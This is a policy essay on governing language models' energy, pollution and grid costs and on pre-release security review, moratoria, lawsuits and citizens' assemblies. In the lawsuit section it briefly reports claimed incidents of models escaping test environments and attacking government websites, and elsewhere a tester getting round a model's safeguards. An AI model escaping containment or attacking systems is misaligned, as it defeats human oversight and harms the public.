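The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including the leading language models, to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption. The duty took effect in August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers who don't comply. But developers only have to give the figure to the EU's AI Office when it asks, and they don't have to publish it. On the standard form in the EU's voluntary code of practice, developers report the energy used in training. For inference they report only how much computation the model needs on a benchmark,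 which doesn't show how much electricity is consumed when people use the model. Developers of open models are exempt unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly delayed the rules for high-risk uses of AI and didn't change the energy requirement.

A separate EU law requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing capacity to report their energy use, water use and efficiency every year to a European database. The database publishes totals but keeps each site's figures confidential, so people living near a data centre can't look up how much water it uses. Neither law links a model to the data centres where it runs, and researchers would need that link to check a company's claim about the energy used by one prompt.

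The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from Bernie Sanders, would require the Department of Energy to publish quarterly reports on each AI data centre's energy and water use, emissions and noise. The department could also inspect sites and issue subpoenas, so it could check operators' figures.

### Assessing a project before approving it

An environmental impact assessment requires authorities to study a project's effects before they decide on it. In England, officials first screen the project for likely significant effects on the environment. If such effects are likely, the developer must describe them, the reasonable alternatives it considered and the measures it would take to limit the harm. The public can comment, and the authority must take the assessment and the comments into account.

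In July 2025 British ministers approved a 90-megawatt data centre at Iver, beside the M25 motorway, after the local council had refused it. They did not require a full environmental assessment. The campaign groups Foxglove and Global Action Plan challenged the approval in court, and in January 2026 the government conceded that ministers had been wrong to rely on measures to limit the environmental harm without making sure that the developer would have to carry them out.

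A victory like this is limited because the court reviews how officials reached a decision, not whether the project's benefits outweigh its harms. Officials can carry out the missing assessment, find serious harm and still lawfully approve the same building. The process is still useful because it puts the harm on record and gives neighbours a chance to propose something better.

In the United States, the federal assessment law applies only when a federal agency funds, carries out or approves a project, so it often doesn't cover a private data centre on private land. The Supreme Court narrowed the law further in May 2025, when it held that an agency approving a railway to carry oil out of Utah didn't have to study the effects of the drilling and refining at either end. By the same reasoning, an agency approving a gas pipeline might not have to study the effects of the data centre that will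 burn the gas.

### Charging data centres for the grid

A utility that builds lines for a data centre has to recover the cost from someone, even if the data centre never uses all the power it asked for. In July 2025, Ohio's utility regulator approved a data centre tariff for AEP Ohio, a utility that owns power lines but not power plants. Under it, new data centres above 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85 per cent of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. They must also show that they can afford this, and they must pay a fee if they leave early.

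Suppose a data centre reserves 100 megawatts but uses only 30, and the charge for lines is $8,000 a month per megawatt. It would pay $240,000 a month without the minimum, and $680,000 with it, because it would be charged for 85 megawatts. Other customers would not have to cover the $440,000 difference.

The state's consumer advocate supported the tariff, while large technology companies argued that it singled out data centres. AEP Ohio later reported that requests for new connections had fallen from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Some of that drop probably came from speculative projects that the utility might otherwise have built for, though some could have come from real projects that went elsewhere.

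The tariff can't do much about the price of generation. AEP Ohio's customers get their electricity through PJM, whose capacity auctions spread the extra cost of supplying data centres across the whole region. An Ohio regulator can't change the rules of those auctions.

CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill* reports that Senator Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, stopped a House bill on data centres' energy costs because he thought it too weak, and proposed his own. Senate Democrats blocked the House bill again in September 2026 for the same reason, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. In November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to begin debate on a much broader bill, one part of which would make data centre developers pay for the power and grid upgrades they need. Greenwood (2026), *Senators who voted against data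 centers paying own energy bills*, lists the opponents, at least 21 of them Democrats. The headline is a little unfair to them, because the bill would also speed up federal reviews of energy and infrastructure projects, which a senator could oppose while still wanting developers to pay these costs.

Another bill, the GRID Act, would require data centres to have their own power source, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). Like New York's order, it could protect households from higher electricity bills but also encourage companies to install gas turbines.

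### A tax on the damage

A tariff can recover the cost of a power line, but it doesn't charge anyone for the deaths and warming that power plants cause, as a pollution tax would. Dividing Muller's estimate of $24.6 billion in damage by about 250 TWh of electricity gives roughly $98 per MWh, close to the $101 average he reports. A tax of $98 per MWh would cost the hypothetical 40-megawatt facility, which uses 270,000 MWh a year, about $26 million a year.

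If the facility earns $60 from each MWh of computing after its other costs, the tax makes that computing unprofitable and the operator stops. If it earns $300, the operator pays the tax and continues. No official has to decide whether writing job applications is a better use of electricity than making videos, because the operator and its customers compare the benefit with a price that includes the damage.

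But a tax on emissions would be better than a flat $98, which would charge a data centre running on wind power the same as one running on gas. At Muller's main carbon price, electricity from on-site gas would be taxed at about $122 per MWh, and electricity that released only 50 grams per kWh at $9.50. The facility would save about $30 million a year in tax by switching to the cleaner supply, which would be worthwhile if that supply cost less than about $112 extra per MWh. A separate charge for fine particles and the gases that form them would also give the facility a reason to fit pollution controls.

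The legislature still has to choose the rate. Muller's lower carbon price of $50 a tonne would cut the average tax from $98 to about $40 per MWh.

Actual proposals are much smaller. The Clean Cloud Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would charge data centres and cryptocurrency mines $20 for each ton of emissions above a baseline that falls every year. The charge would rise over time. Even if the $20 charge applied to every ton, it would come to only about $8 per MWh at Muller's average emissions. The European Union already makes power plants buy permits for their carbon, so data centres there pay indirectly through electricity prices.

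A tax on data centres alone would be hard to justify in principle, since a tonne of carbon does the same harm whether the electricity runs a chatbot or an aluminium smelter. It could also push data centres into countries without a tax. The tax wouldn't compensate anyone by itself. People living downwind would get cleaner air if the operator responded by polluting less, but they would receive money only if the legislature decided to pay them.

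### Government review before release

Taxes and tariffs deal with how companies power their models, while the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, deals with what the models can do. It set up a review of their ability to break into computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other "trusted partners". Developers and officials choose these partners together and give them early access so that they can strengthen their defences.

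The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. Officials said that a tester had got round Fable's safeguards in a way that could help someone build a cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the tester had found only a few minor weaknesses, which the government already knew about and other companies' models could also find. The models returned on 1 July.

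The department most likely relied on export control law, which lets it impose a licence requirement by letter, without notice or public comment. Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers this plausible but untested. Export controls suit a model's weights, which someone could copy and take abroad. It is much less clear that a person in Paris who sends a question to a computer in Virginia has received an export.

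#### Is it a licensing system?

Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It released the model widely after getting what Axios called a "green light" in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, although no single step created one. The Center is a liberal think tank that strongly opposes the administration. Conner fears that a president could use the power to favour companies he has invested in or to give his own party early access to a model. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered.

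Conner is right about the practical effect, at least for the most capable models, because a developer that has watched the government force a competitor's models offline has a strong reason to wait for permission. The administration can answer that no formal licence exists, since OpenAI agreed to the request and the order sets no penalty for a developer that refuses to take part. But the arrangement may even be worse than a formal licence, which would normally come with a published standard, a deadline and a right of appeal.

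Other critics think the order does too little. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the classified test is a sound basis for reviewing models but that the review should be compulsory. A second article in the journal calls key parts of the process "undefined or inscrutable". Both complaints suggest a need for legislation, because no agency now has clear authority to license models and courts have become less willing to let agencies read new powers into old laws. If judges treat a model's software or answers as speech, a licensing law would also need to provide clear standards, quick decisions and access to the courts.

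#### Security and public benefit

A security review checks whether a model could help someone do serious damage, which is different from judging whether its total benefits to the public exceed its total costs. Suppose a new model is useless for hacking and is worth $10 million more to its users than the previous one, but training it causes $50 million of pollution damage. It would pass the security review and fail a cost–benefit test. Another model might bring billions of dollars of benefits and still be too dangerous to release before hospitals and banks have fixed the security flaws in their software.

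*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the order as part of a shift in which decisions about who may use these models move from open politics to national security. The shift also narrows the issues considered, because officials who test the models' hacking ability have no reason to consider electricity bills or young people's jobs.

Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, suggested vetting models before release "just like an FDA drug". The FDA, the US drug regulator, weighs a medicine's benefits against its risks to patients, but it doesn't consider whether the medicine is worth its price or better than a cheaper one. A similar review of models could therefore approve a huge model that barely improves on a small one.

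State safety laws are similarly narrow. Laws in California, New York and Illinois make large developers publish plans for managing severe risks and report serious incidents, and Illinois will also require independent audits. A developer could obey all three and still release a model whose costs far exceed its benefits.

The public has had almost no part in the federal review. Officials finished the framework in August but didn't publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy is suing for the text (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that on 30 October the government refused to give the group any of the 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework. The refusal came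 despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Keeping the test secret makes sense because publishing it could help attackers and let developers train a model to score just below the threshold. Those risks don't explain why the public can't know the legal authority for the framework, which Protect Democracy also asked for.

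### A national moratorium

Sanders's bill would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress had passed laws addressing nearly all these costs and had expressly ended the ban. Those laws would have to require the federal government to approve AI products as safe and effective before release, and ensure that workers share in the economic gains. They would also have to prevent new data centres from raising anyone's electricity bills, harming the environment or receiving subsidies, and give affected communities the power to reject them.

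The bill covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", and any site above 20 megawatts that has very dense server racks or liquid cooling. The second test stops companies from avoiding the halt by calling an AI data centre something else, but it could also cover a supercomputer built for weather forecasting. The bill does not define "upgrading", so the halt might prevent an operator from replacing old chips with more efficient ones or fitting pollution controls to its turbines.

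The conditions are also very strict. Every large building does some harm to the environment, so a court that read the bill literally might find that no data centre could qualify. None of the conditions involves comparing costs with benefits. A data centre that raised household bills by a few cents would fail even if it brought those households much larger gains. That is defensible if the aim is to protect people from costs they never agreed to, but it has more to do with who gets a say than with whether the benefits justify the costs.

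The halt would not apply to existing data centres, where companies could go on training and releasing models. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws, to stop companies from building abroad instead. Singapore had no such power when data centres went to Johor. But the ban wouldn't stop a country from using Chinese chips, and it would hurt allies that had chosen different rules.

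Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the bill in March 2026. Sanders objected to "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" making decisions that will reshape the economy and democracy (Office of Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

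Neither chamber of Congress had passed the moratorium bill when a group of House Democrats called for its passage on 17 November, two weeks after their party won both chambers in the midterm elections. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports that the group included Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the committee that controls which bills reach the House floor. Newsweek reports that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, has also called for a moratorium. But unfinished bills expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so supporters will have to reintroduce this one. They would then normally need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who wants more data centres.

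### Asking a judge to stop development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The four nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing more advanced models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) emphasises biological weapons and cyberattacks, so the case is mainly about dangerous abilities rather than pollution or electricity bills.

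The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. They consider five practices unlawful, including developing superintelligence and building AI systems that improve themselves, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community. Their evidence includes the executives' warnings and incidents in which models escaped from test environments and attacked government websites, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

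In California, whether an interference is unreasonable generally depends on how the seriousness of the harm compares with the social usefulness of the conduct. Courts have often used a similar comparison to decide whether a business practice is unfair. If the case gets that far, the judge may have to consider something close to whether developing these models is worth the risk, which none of the regulators in this section has to consider.

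The case may well not get that far. The nonprofits first have to show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct, though California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes meet this requirement by showing that it diverted staff time to the problem. Judges can also decline to make complicated economic policy under this law and leave it to the legislature. And most of the feared harm hasn't happened. An executive's warning shows that he takes a danger seriously, but a judge can't learn from it how likely the danger is or whether an order against five American companies would reduce it. By 13 November none of the companies had filed a response and no court had ruled.

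State governments are in a stronger position, because protecting the public is their job. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and in September it asked the judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states sued in October, seeking penalties and an order barring self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models share human values. Florida's request was still pending in mid-November. Claims Journal reports that after the state filed it, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The filing may have influenced that decision, or OpenAI may have had its own reasons.

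A lawsuit can therefore matter before anyone wins it, and it can force companies to hand over documents they would not otherwise publish. But the judge hears mainly from the two sides and their experts. People who depend on chatbots for their work, or who live beside the turbines, can ask to submit their views, but no one is required to seek them out.

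## Citizens' assemblies and other forms of public deliberation

A citizens' assembly is meant to show what ordinary people would recommend after studying a question properly. Organisers choose residents by lottery, and the residents hear evidence, discuss it for several days and make recommendations. A referendum, by contrast, counts the opinions people already hold, and a judge hears mainly from the two sides of a case.

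### How an assembly works

Belgium's foreign ministry ran a panel on AI from February to April 2024, while the country held the presidency of the EU Council. The Belgian presidency's official account, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), describes the process in unusual detail.

The organisers first sent invitations to 16,200 randomly chosen people. Half went to people in less favourable socioeconomic circumstances, who are less likely to accept. About 7 per cent of those invited, or 1,170 people, signed up.

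In a second draw, the organisers chose 60 of these volunteers to match targets for region, language, age, sex and social background. For example, 57 per cent of Belgians live in Flanders, so about 34 of the 60 seats were for Flemish volunteers. The organisers gave young people more than their share of seats, partly because under-16s can't vote. They also paid each member €320 and arranged childcare, so that fewer people would have to refuse for practical reasons.

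Balancing a panel corrects only for the traits that organisers measure. More than nine in ten of the people invited ignored or declined the invitation, and those who came may have been unusually interested in AI. Before the first session, members rated the statement that AI has many useful applications 4.9 out of 5 on average.

The members of the Belgian panel watched demonstrations of 15 AI applications, questioned experts and chose the themes they wanted to study. On the third weekend, experts criticised the panel's draft, and the members revised it and voted on each of its nine messages. In a good assembly, the experts disagree, and an independent committee checks that the evidence is balanced. Most of the discussion takes place in small groups with a trained facilitator, because a few confident speakers can dominate a room of 60.

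The last step is the official response, in which the sponsor should explain which recommendations it accepts and why it rejects the others. The Belgian members wrote that they had done their part and now expected decision makers to do the same.

### Deliberative polls and consensus conferences

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of people answers a survey, reads a balanced briefing, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then answers the same survey again. The participants don't have to agree on anything, because the poll measures how their answers change.

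The better polls also survey a control group that doesn't deliberate. Suppose support for a rule rises from 50 to 62 per cent among participants and from 50 to 54 per cent in the control group. Something in the news probably caused 4 points of the rise, and deliberation the other 8. For Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, held in October 2025, 254 people discussed Colorado's AI law and another 340 served as controls. (That law covers software that makes decisions about people, in housing for example, rather than language models.)

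The Belgian panel had no control group, which makes its change of opinion hard to interpret. Average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. Agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5, although the same people warned in their final text of rising unemployment and a threat to many professions. Fifteen demonstrations of useful AI on the first day may have contributed to these changes.

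Consensus conferences are an older and smaller model. The Danish Board of Technology, which advised Denmark's parliament, began holding them in 1987. Typically, 10 to 16 lay people spent two weekends preparing, chose their own questions, put them to experts in public and wrote a report that all of them could accept. After the first conference, on gene technology, parliament kept the genetic modification of animals out of a public research programme. But a dozen people can't represent a country, and the pressure to agree may hide disagreements.

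### What organisers have asked about AI

Belgium's panel, the Stanford forums, the AI companies' experiments and a Korean assembly on climate policy all consulted the public about AI, but none asked whether language models are worth their costs.

The Belgian panel came close to considering whether AI's benefits justify its costs, although it was not asked to. Its official questions were broad, covering how AI should develop in Europe, its risks and opportunities, and what European bodies and companies should focus on over the next five years. The members chose the environment as one of their themes and concluded that AI's environmental costs should be compared with its "potential benefits for humanity". They thought the costs of AI for healthcare acceptable because it can save lives. To discourage "useless applications", they proposed an EU regulation that would assess every use of AI against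 set criteria and fine the suppliers of uses that failed.

Officials would then have to judge the social value of each use, which a pollution tax would not require. One member objected that the plan would mainly punish research, and that it was unclear whether the user or the developer was the polluter. Another asked why AI should be charged for its electricity use when other software wasn't. Both are good objections, and the final report includes them.

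Members also depend on the figures experts give them. The Belgians were told that 14 billion views of one online video used as much energy as every household in Ghent uses in a year. If Ghent has 120,000 households using 3,000 kWh of electricity each, that is about 26 Wh per view, or over 100 times the energy used by the median Gemini prompt. This seems high for a short video, but few people could check it during a weekend session.

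The members presented their results to politicians and companies on 25 May 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024). This was too late to influence the EU AI Act, which the European Parliament had approved in March, between the panel's first and second weekends. A statement published by Press Club acknowledged that EU policy did not sufficiently address the members' concerns about the environment and deepfakes.

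AI companies have asked the public narrower questions. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 deliberative poll on how AI agents should behave, organised with Meta, Microsoft and four other companies. The 503 participants, from the United States and India, favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones, but were more open to such uses if, for example, the agent needed approval before completing an action. An earlier forum with Meta, on generative AI, had 1,545 participants, according to CDDRL's *Science and Technology*.

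In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave, but said the results would not bind it for now. The same year, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals, in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic then trained a research model on the rules they favoured. The participants voted without meeting to discuss the rules, so the project was closer to a poll than to an assembly.

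The Collective Intelligence Project, which worked with Anthropic on that experiment, also runs a series of international consultations called Global Dialogues. According to Naismith's *Democratizing AI*, one round asked roughly 1,000 people in 63 countries about relationships between people and chatbots. Many disliked the idea of AI replacing intimate relationships, although a significant number made exceptions for uses such as palliative care.

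South Korea's 200-member Climate Citizens' Assembly has come closest to the question of data centres. Climate Assembly Wiki's *AI and Data Centers*, part of an unofficial archive kept by a moderator, lists the issues for 2026, including whether the law should limit the number of data centres around Seoul and whether new ones should run entirely on renewable power from the day they open. Climate Assembly Wiki's *Renewable Allocation* adds the question of whether data centres, electric cars, exporters or households should get scarce renewable electricity first. Answering it requires comparing the value of computing with that of other uses, but not deciding whether the computing is worthwhile at all.

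### How much power the public had

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) grades public processes by how much of a decision the authority in charge, such as a company or government, has handed over. Two of the co-authors work for Meta, one of the companies graded. The table applies the paper's scale to the cases above. The grades for Belgium, Korea and Stanford's 2025 forum follow from the paper's definitions, and the others come directly from the paper.

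| Level | What the public process does | Examples in AI |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing; the authority decides alone | Most decisions to train or release a model |
| L1 | Gives advice, which the authority interprets as it likes | Belgian panel, Korean assembly, Stanford's 2025 forum, Meta's forums, Collective Constitutional AI |
| L2 | Produces a decision that takes effect unless the authority rejects it by a procedure set in advance | None of these cases |
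| L3 | Makes a binding decision | None of these cases |
| L4 | Makes binding decisions and starts automatically under set conditions | Meta's Oversight Board, for individual posts only |
| L5 | Also decides when and how the public takes part | None of these cases |

A high grade isn't enough on its own. The Oversight Board, for example, can overrule Meta on whether a post stays up, but its members are not a representative sample of any population.

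The scale also fits some institutions awkwardly. Belgium's German-speaking community was the first in the country to make a citizens' assembly a permanent part of its decision-making, according to Den Dooven (2024). A council of residents chosen by lottery picks the topics, a power that belongs near the top of the scale. But the regional parliament only has to debate the assembly's recommendations and explain any refusal, so they are still advisory.

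Ovadya and colleagues think the case for letting the public make a decision is strongest when it harms outsiders, those people can't easily opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the effort. Turbine exhaust meets all three conditions. They don't want the public to decide everything, and some matters, such as the tone of a chatbot's jokes, meet none of the conditions.

### Who sets the question, and who can ignore the answer

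A company that pays for a public forum can limit the discussion to how its product should work and leave out whether the product should exist. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* describes the topics as questions the industry was already considering. Stanford had academics and non-profit groups check the briefing materials for balance, which protects against slanted evidence but can't add questions that are missing from the agenda.

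Organisations other than companies can also frame a question to suit themselves. Digital Empowerment Foundation's *Just AI, Just Land* (2026), a presentation for an Indian "citizen jury" on data centres, opens with the growing resistance to them worldwide. Even a technical detail can favour one side. 한겨레21's *원전 공론화 파행… 바늘 허리에 실 매려다, 꼬여버린 시간표* (2026) reports that a Korean deliberation on nuclear power faltered in December 2026 over whether to consider the period to 2040 or to 2050. Reactors take so long to build that they look much less useful if the discussion stops at 2040. It is probably best to let an independent body, or the citizens themselves, write the question.

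Sponsors can also ignore the results. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 150-member climate convention "without filter", but the members later gave his government 3.3 out of 10 for how it had handled the proposals. Ovadya and colleagues note that Anthropic used only one clause from the public's rules in Collective Constitutional AI to train a model it released. They argue that the project could have reached L2 if Anthropic had said in advance how it would decide whether to accept the results.

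In Korea the government made some large decisions while its citizens' assembly was still meeting. Prime Minister Han Seong-sook told the members on 29 August 2026 that officials could not settle climate policy alone, and promised to use their conclusions, according to 이데일리's *한성숙 총리 "기후정책에 시민 논의 적극 반영"* (2026). But the climate ministry had already announced its strategy for powering AI (Jung, 2026, *Korea unveils plan to power AI boom entirely with clean energy*). On 20 August the government forecast that the country would need another 27 gigawatts, and parliament passed laws to speed up new power lines. Opponents of the lines called the public debates on the power plan rushed and deceptive, according to 정 (2026), in *이재명정부의 전기본…'졸속'에 '속도전' '일방적 자료' [지금은 기후위기]*. The plan was not due until October, so the assembly still had a chance to influence it.

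*Data Centres Need a Social License to Operate* (Verhulst and Chwalisz, 2026) recommends assemblies for data centres, partly because public hearings often come after officials have made the main decisions. Chwalisz runs an organisation that promotes assemblies, so she has an interest in recommending them. Korea's experience suggests that assemblies can also come too late.

### Can a lottery give anyone authority?

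Voters don't elect the members of an assembly and can't remove them. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that following an assembly's recommendations would require the public to defer blindly to people who no longer think as it does. The Belgian figures illustrate her point, because even if the panel's trust in AI resembled the country's in February, it probably didn't by the end of April.

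Fishkin replies that the change is the reason for holding the exercise, because it shows what the public would think if it had the same time and information. His argument holds only if the sample is representative and another group would reach much the same view. A random sample of 60 has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so a 60–40 vote doesn't establish what most informed Belgians would want. For a sample of 503, the margin is about 4 points. Neither margin accounts for people who declined to take part or for the influence of particular speakers.

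Choosing participants by lottery is much better than an open invitation if the aim is to represent the public. Assemble's *Belfast Assembly on AI and Data Centres* invites anyone to help write a charter of changes to demand from politicians. *City residents to have their say on AI and data centre boom* (Price, 2026) reports plans for a similar "people's assembly" in Cardiff. Open invitations are a reasonable way to organise a campaign, but the people most worried about data centres are the most likely to come.

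Ireland used a citizens' assembly on abortion without giving its members the final decision. In 2017, 64 per cent of the 99-member assembly voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reason. A parliamentary committee then examined the recommendations, and in a referendum the following year 66 per cent of voters voted to remove the constitutional ban. The members' authority didn't have to rest on their selection by lottery, because elected politicians and then the whole electorate could reject what they recommended. This answers most of Lafont's objection, but a country can't hold a referendum on every rule for AI.

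### Cost, speed and the people who aren't there

France's climate convention cost more than €5 million, which is a lot for a town council but under 0.2 per cent of what Amazon plans to spend on its data centre in Wilmington. Time is a more serious problem than cost. The Belgian panel needed months of preparation and three months of meetings, while the US government's review of a new model takes up to 30 days. An assembly couldn't review each release, but it could recommend a standard for approving models.

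Ovadya and colleagues reply that better methods and software can speed up democratic processes. Stanford's forum already used an online platform with AI assistance, and the Belgian organisers tested software that summarised discussions. But People Powered's *The challenges AI presents* quotes Brendan Halloran, a member of that participation network, who worries about what is lost when people have less contact with one another. If software collects participants' opinions separately and merges them, participants don't have to listen to people who disagree with them.

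A national assembly also excludes people abroad, who will suffer much of the climate damage. Global Dialogues includes some of them, but its 1,000 participants come from 63 countries, an average of about 16 per country, which is too few to represent each one. Holding similar assemblies in several countries and comparing the results would be fairer, though no government would have to act on another country's recommendations.

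People who aren't born yet can't attend an assembly, though extra seats for young people help a little. In the Japanese town of Yahaba, organisers asked some residents to deliberate as if they were living in 2060. This makes distant effects harder to overlook but still relies on guessing what later generations will want. A court can also require a legislature to protect future generations. In August 2024 South Korea's Constitutional Court ruled that the lack of emission targets for 2031 to 2049 violated their rights, and gave parliament until 28 February 2026 to fix the law. Parliament organised a public deliberation, which, according to Bizhankook, reported on 13 April, six weeks after the deadline.

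### An assembly on the costs and benefits of language models

A national assembly of about 150 people could take up the question that none of these processes asked. It could consider what conditions a new data centre should meet, what a developer should have to show before releasing a powerful model, and who should pay for the damage. These questions would be more useful than simply asking whether language models are worth their costs, because a yes or no would not tell a legislature what to do.

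The lottery would need to balance chatbot users and non-users as well as age, region and income. A random sample of 150 people might include only one or two who live beside a data centre, so the organisers could reserve extra seats for them, as the Belgians did for young people. They should also publish the vote counts without those extra members, so that readers can see whether the extra members changed a result.

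Members could change the figures in the national sum and see how the total changes. If one expert defended a carbon price of $190 a tonne and another $50, members could try both. They could also vary the value of chatbots to people who refused $500, or the weight given to a poor household's losses. Experts would argue over the facts, while members would concentrate on value judgements, such as how much a neighbour's clean air should count against a stranger's convenience. Members couldn't work out the probability of a catastrophe, but they could say how large a risk they would accept for a given gain in health or income.

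Two assemblies could meet at the same time and hear different speakers. If both recommended the same conditions, it would be much harder to dismiss the result as a product of the choice of speakers. A control group would show how much opinion had changed for other reasons. Peeroo and Wolf (2026), who studied a data centre project at Potters Bar in England, recommend independently resourced public scrutiny. An assembly would also need independent resources, including a budget that neither ministers nor developers could cut halfway through.

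The legislature should set the terms by law before the assembly first meets. It could require the government to answer every recommendation within three months, with reasons for each refusal, and commit itself to a recorded vote within six months. This arrangement would still be L1, but ignoring the assembly would be more embarrassing. For a narrow subject, such as which energy figures developers must publish, the legislature could use L2, under which the assembly's recommended rule would take effect unless the legislature voted it down by a fixed date.

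Members could meet again a year later to ask ministers what they had done. By then developers would have released several new models, and some of the assembly's figures would be out of date.
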